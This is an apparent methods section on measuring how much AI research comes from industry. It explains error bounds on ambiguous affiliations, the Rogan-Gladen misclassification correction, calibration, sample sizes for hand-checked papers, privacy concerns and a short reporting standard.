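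## Estimating the error and reporting a range

Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest industry shares that their ambiguous cases allow, or check a sample by hand and use the results to correct the total. Either method avoids looking up every author's employment records, which isn't possible for a set of thousands of papers.

### Bounds on the share

Let I be the share of authors (or papers) that a study codes as clearly industry, and U the share it can't place. The true industry share lies between I, if none of the ambiguous cases belong to industry, and I + U, if all of them do.

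*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) covers 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences held between 2010 and 2019. It labels 14,400 of the 18,405 authors as academic, 1,865 as industry and 2,140 as "academia/industry".

lower bound = 1,865 / 18,405 = 10.1%

upper bound = (1,865 + 2,140) / 18,405 = 21.8%

The interpretation of this range depends on whether people in the middle group held both affiliations at once or one after the other, which Kotseruba and colleagues don't explain. The total covers ten years, so the group could include both a professor who listed a university and a company on the same paper and a student who finished her doctorate in 2013 and then joined a company. The student's affiliation is clear in any single year. If everyone in the group had changed jobs, both bounds would be exact, with 21.8% being the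 share of authors who published from a company at some point and 10.1% the share who published only from companies.

The yearly figures suggest that job changes between years don't explain all the authors with both kinds of affiliation. Their share rose from under 1% in 2010 to 9% in 2019, while the share of authors with only company affiliations rose from 7% to 17%. Some of that 9% may still have changed jobs during the year. Kotseruba and colleagues' database stores each author's affiliations paper by paper, so anyone with access could separate people who listed both kinds on one paper from people who listed them on different papers or in different years.

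Bounds for each year also show whether the trend depends on the ambiguous group. Industry's share of authors was about 7% to 8% in 2010 and 17% to 26% in 2019, so it rose by between 9 and 19 percentage points, however the ambiguous authors are coded.

These bounds assume that the clear labels are right. Like Hagendorff and Meding, Kotseruba and colleagues can't detect company posts that authors leave off their papers, so the 14,400 academics include some people with such posts. They also label a "Toyota Research Institute in Chicago" as industry. If they mean the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a graduate school, the 1,865 include some academics.

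*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys work by Horowitz, Manski and Molinari on bounds for data with errors like these. The simplest version assumes a maximum error rate. If at most 5% of all authors have a clear label that is wrong, the bounds widen by five percentage points in each direction, to 5.1% and 26.8%.

Bounds can be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. Bounds for the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal studied have the same problem. If anywhere from none to all of the papers with unknown affiliations could be industry papers, industry's share under the any-author rule was between 26% and 58% in 2021 and between 22% and 59% in 2025. The share could have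 fallen by 36 percentage points or risen by 33. Inspecting 50 unknown papers from each year narrowed each year's range to less than ten points.

### Correcting the share from a checked sample

A hand-checked sample can also measure errors among the papers that a study did label. It gives two error rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true industry papers that the study labels as industry, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true university papers that it labels as university. Papers labelled as industry are a mixture of industry papers that the study caught and university papers that it mislabelled:

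observed share = Se × true share + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

corrected share = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a short modern introduction.

For example, if a study labels 30% of its papers as industry, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected share is 0.28 / 0.78, or 35.9%. In a set of 1,000 papers, about 359 would be from industry. The study correctly labels 287 of them and wrongly labels 13 of the 641 university papers as industry, for a total of 300.

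The same method can overcount in one set of papers and undercount in another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models that grade answers, and show that the raw figure is too high when the true share is below a certain level and too low when it is above that level. With the error rates in the example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true share of 9.1%. A conference with a true industry share of 5% would show 5.9%, and one with 40% would show 33.2%, so the raw counts would understate the difference between them.

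A single accuracy figure is not enough for the correction. Maganur and Kejriwal's language model labelled 93 of 100 test papers correctly. If 40 of those 100 papers were truly industry, the observed share would be 33% if all seven mistakes were missed industry papers, and 47% if all seven were university papers labelled as industry.

The formula can also give a negative share or one above 100%. Suppose a study classifies 1% of papers as industry papers. If its specificity were really 0.98, it should have found about 2% even in a set with no industry papers, so the formula gives a negative share. Unless the result is due to chance, it means that the error rates don't fit the papers they are applied to.

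### A trend that comes from the labels

If a study gets worse at recognising companies, industry's share will appear to fall. Here the true share is 40% in both years and specificity is always 0.98:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Observed share | 37.2% | 29.2% |
| Corrected with each year's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 0.80 | 45.1% | 34.9% |

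The observed share falls by eight points only because the study misses more companies in the later year. Correcting both years with the average sensitivity increases this false decline to just over ten points, because the formula magnifies any difference between the years that it doesn't account for.

A large fall in sensitivity is realistic. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles. In the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had a recognised institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. In the next version, the figures were 84% and 54%. If institutions were missing at random and a study counted articles without one as non-industry, a constant true industry share of 40% would appear to fall from 38% in 2023 to 24% in 2025 in the September copy. Jahn's figures cover journals from commercial publishers,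 so the loss may differ for AI conferences and preprints.

Leaving those articles out of the total would remove the false decline if they were missing at random, but they aren't. The newer version had institutions for only 6.3% of Elsevier's articles from 2025, while Wiley's coverage remained stable. A topic that appears mostly in Elsevier journals would nearly vanish from the count.

Sensitivity also differs between companies. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex had assigned 81 works to OpenAI, but 236 works had the company's name in the raw affiliation text. For DeepMind, the figures were 801 and 1,182. DeepMind therefore has about ten times as many works as OpenAI by the database's labels, but about five times as many by the raw text.

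Cottier and colleagues added 82 OpenAI works by hand. This raised the company's citations from about 13,000 to 20,000 but lowered its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96, because its average number of authors nearly doubled. They also removed a 2017 reprint of a 2012 paper on image recognition, which had over 18,000 citations. OpenAlex had credited the reprint to OpenAI, where one author was working by 2017, although the original paper had no company affiliations.

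Edwards and colleagues recommend calculating the correction separately for each group when error rates differ. A study of AI safety therefore needs its own checked sample, because failing to recognise Anthropic matters far more among AI safety papers than among all AI papers.

### What the checked sample should contain

Researchers should draw the sample at random from all the papers, not just the ambiguous ones, because the papers that look purely academic are where the count misses authors' company jobs.

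The check also has to use more than the title page, which can't reveal a post that the author left off. Better evidence can come from several places:

- **Footnotes and acknowledgements** refer to the particular paper, so they are the best place to start. They often mention internships and changes of employer.
- **CVs and personal websites** cover whole careers, but many don't give exact dates. Annotators can also read them differently, and in the study by Abdalla and colleagues they agreed least about internships.
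- **OpenReview profiles** have dates and are common among authors at AI conferences.
- **ORCID records**, which are career histories attached to a researcher's identification number, can confirm job changes. *The many faces of mobility* describes a test of this kind.
- **Questions to the authors** can settle what no record shows, such as where somebody did the work.

A missing entry in a profile doesn't show that a person had no company post. *Impact-Oriented Contextual Scholar Profiling using Self-Citation Graphs* (2023) used OpenReview to identify who had supervised whom. It counted a supervisor's absence from a student's profile as a "no" only if the student had named someone else for every year in question, and otherwise left the pair unlabelled. A coder could apply the same rule to company posts, recording "no" only when the profile lists another employer for the period, though this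 would still miss a part-time post that the author never entered.

ORCID has larger gaps. According to *Open Reproducible Publication Research* (2023), only 23% of ORCID records contained any employment information. The records are still useful where people have filled them in. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) reports that a measure based on printed affiliations identified a majority, but not all, of the researchers whose ORCID histories showed a move.

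Surveys can let people report more than one affiliation. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 82.8% of 2,385 respondents were academics and 22.7% were from industry. These add up to 105.5%, so at least 5.5% of respondents, or about 130 people, belonged to both. But a general question about affiliation doesn't show how to classify a particular paper. To decide that, researchers should ask who paid the author during the work, where the author did it, and whether a company had to approve the paper.

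People who are easy to check may differ from everyone else. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) warns that a test validated on hospital patients, who tend to have severe disease, may perform differently in the general population. Similarly, a sample of professors with detailed websites could make a study look better at finding company jobs than it is.

### How many papers to check

The number of papers to check depends on the error rates and on how the researchers use the sample. The simplest approach is to ignore the automatic labels and report the industry share among the checked papers. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses both the automatic labels and the checked papers, and it usually needs fewer checks when the labels are accurate.

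Another method, calibration, uses the proportion of papers under each label that are really industry papers. In the example of 1,000 papers, this is 287 of the 300 labelled as industry (95.7%) and 72 of the 700 labelled as university (10.3%). Applying these two rates to the observed share gives 35.9% again. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) names calibration and the Rogan-Gladen type of correction as the two most promising methods in an earlier comparison.

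The table shows about how many randomly chosen papers each method needs for a 95% confidence interval of a given width, using the example's error rates and assuming the full dataset is very large.

| Method | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the checked papers alone | 350 | 980 | 2,200 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 180 | 490 | 1,100 |
| Calibration | 120 | 330 | 740 |

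Calibration needs the fewest papers, but its rates apply only to the set from which the sample came. Suppose the true share falls to 20% the next year while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The observed share is then 17.6%. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to 20%, while the old calibration rates give 25.3% because they come from a year with a higher share of industry papers. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula for this reason. It is safer for carrying error rates from one year to another, as long as sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

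When labels are poor, correcting the estimate can leave a wider margin of error than counting the checked papers alone. If sensitivity in the example were 0.60, the margin with 200 checked papers would be about ±7.5 points after the Rogan-Gladen correction, compared with ±6.6 from counting only those 200 papers.

When either the sensitivity or the specificity is estimated from only a few checks, it can account for most of the uncertainty in the corrected figure. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV prevalence of 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so the estimate is compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which they estimated from only 32 people. In the industry example, most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, so checking more true industry papers would help. But checking more of the papers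 labelled as industry makes the sensitivity look too high unless researchers reweight the sample, because it then includes too few of the industry papers that were mislabelled.

These numbers apply to each group that needs its own error rates. Estimating five years separately to within ±5 points would take about 900 checked papers with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The difference between two of those years would still have a margin of about ±7 points, so a real change of eight points would be barely detectable.

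The method used to calculate the interval also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that came close to the intended 95% coverage in simulations with 200 checked cases. Another option is to resample the data thousands of times, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does to compare peer reviews. It redraws whole papers, together with the error rates, because reviews of the same paper are related. A study that counts authors should do the same, since co-authors often share an employer.

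### Cost, privacy and the lack of an agreed label

Checking is slow. Kotseruba and colleagues had to correct the extracted data by hand for more than half of their papers just to get the printed affiliations right. At ten minutes per author, checking 180 papers with four authors each would take 120 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time for a study that covers tens of thousands of papers and is meant to influence policy. Checking may take less time under the any-author rule, because a coder can stop working on a paper as soon as one author turns out to be company staff.

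A study that can't do this can still use a range of plausible error rates. For example, if the observed share is 30%, a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.90 and a specificity between 0.95 and 0.99 give corrected shares from 29% to 42%. This range is reliable only if the guessed error rates are realistic.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the check builds a file on people's jobs and income without their asking. Abdalla and colleagues let people withdraw, and their published chart did not name companies with fewer than five authors. Other studies could do the same and publish the error rates without the individual records. Withdrawals could bias the sample if people with company ties are more likely to leave, but the effect can be bounded. Abdalla and colleagues lost 20 of 701 people, who could change the share of the original sample with company ties by at most 2.9 points.

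The hardest objection to answer is that there is no true label to check against. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers a similar problem in medicine, which is how to estimate prevalence when no test for a disease is certain. But an animal either has the disease or doesn't, whereas two people who know everything about a professor's contracts can still disagree about whether her paper is industry research.

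Researchers can choose a definition of industry authorship before they check a sample of papers. The coder should record facts, such as who paid each author and where they did the work, and apply the definition afterwards. Researchers can then use the same sample to estimate separate error rates for several definitions. A search of printed affiliations might identify 90% of the papers written at companies but only 60% of those with an author on a company payroll, because many professors who also work for a company leave it off their university papers.

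### A short reporting standard

A study that publishes an industry share should state:

- **The unit.** The share may be of papers, authors, credit or citations. The study should also list which organisations count as companies and which laboratories it merges with their parents. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that databases disagree partly because they draw the boundaries of an institution differently.
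- **The date of reference.** The study should say at what point an author's employer counts, and give the date of its copy of the database.
- **The treatment of dual affiliations and interns.** *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences* (2022) sets a good example by saying openly that double affiliations are common and that it counts only the first one. A study should also explain whether it reads footnotes and how it codes an intern who lists only a university.
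- **Results under at least two counting rules.** The any-author and company-only shares are the most useful pair, because they are the two extremes (60% and 20% in the ten-paper example).
- **The uncertain cases.** The study should give the number of papers it couldn't label and, if it checked a sample, the sensitivity, the specificity and the corrected range.

A result in this form might read: "Of 10,000 conference papers, 30% list at least one company author and 6% list only company authors. After checking 180 papers against authors' employers at the time of the work, we estimate that 36% of the 10,000 had an author employed by a company (95% interval 31% to 41%)."
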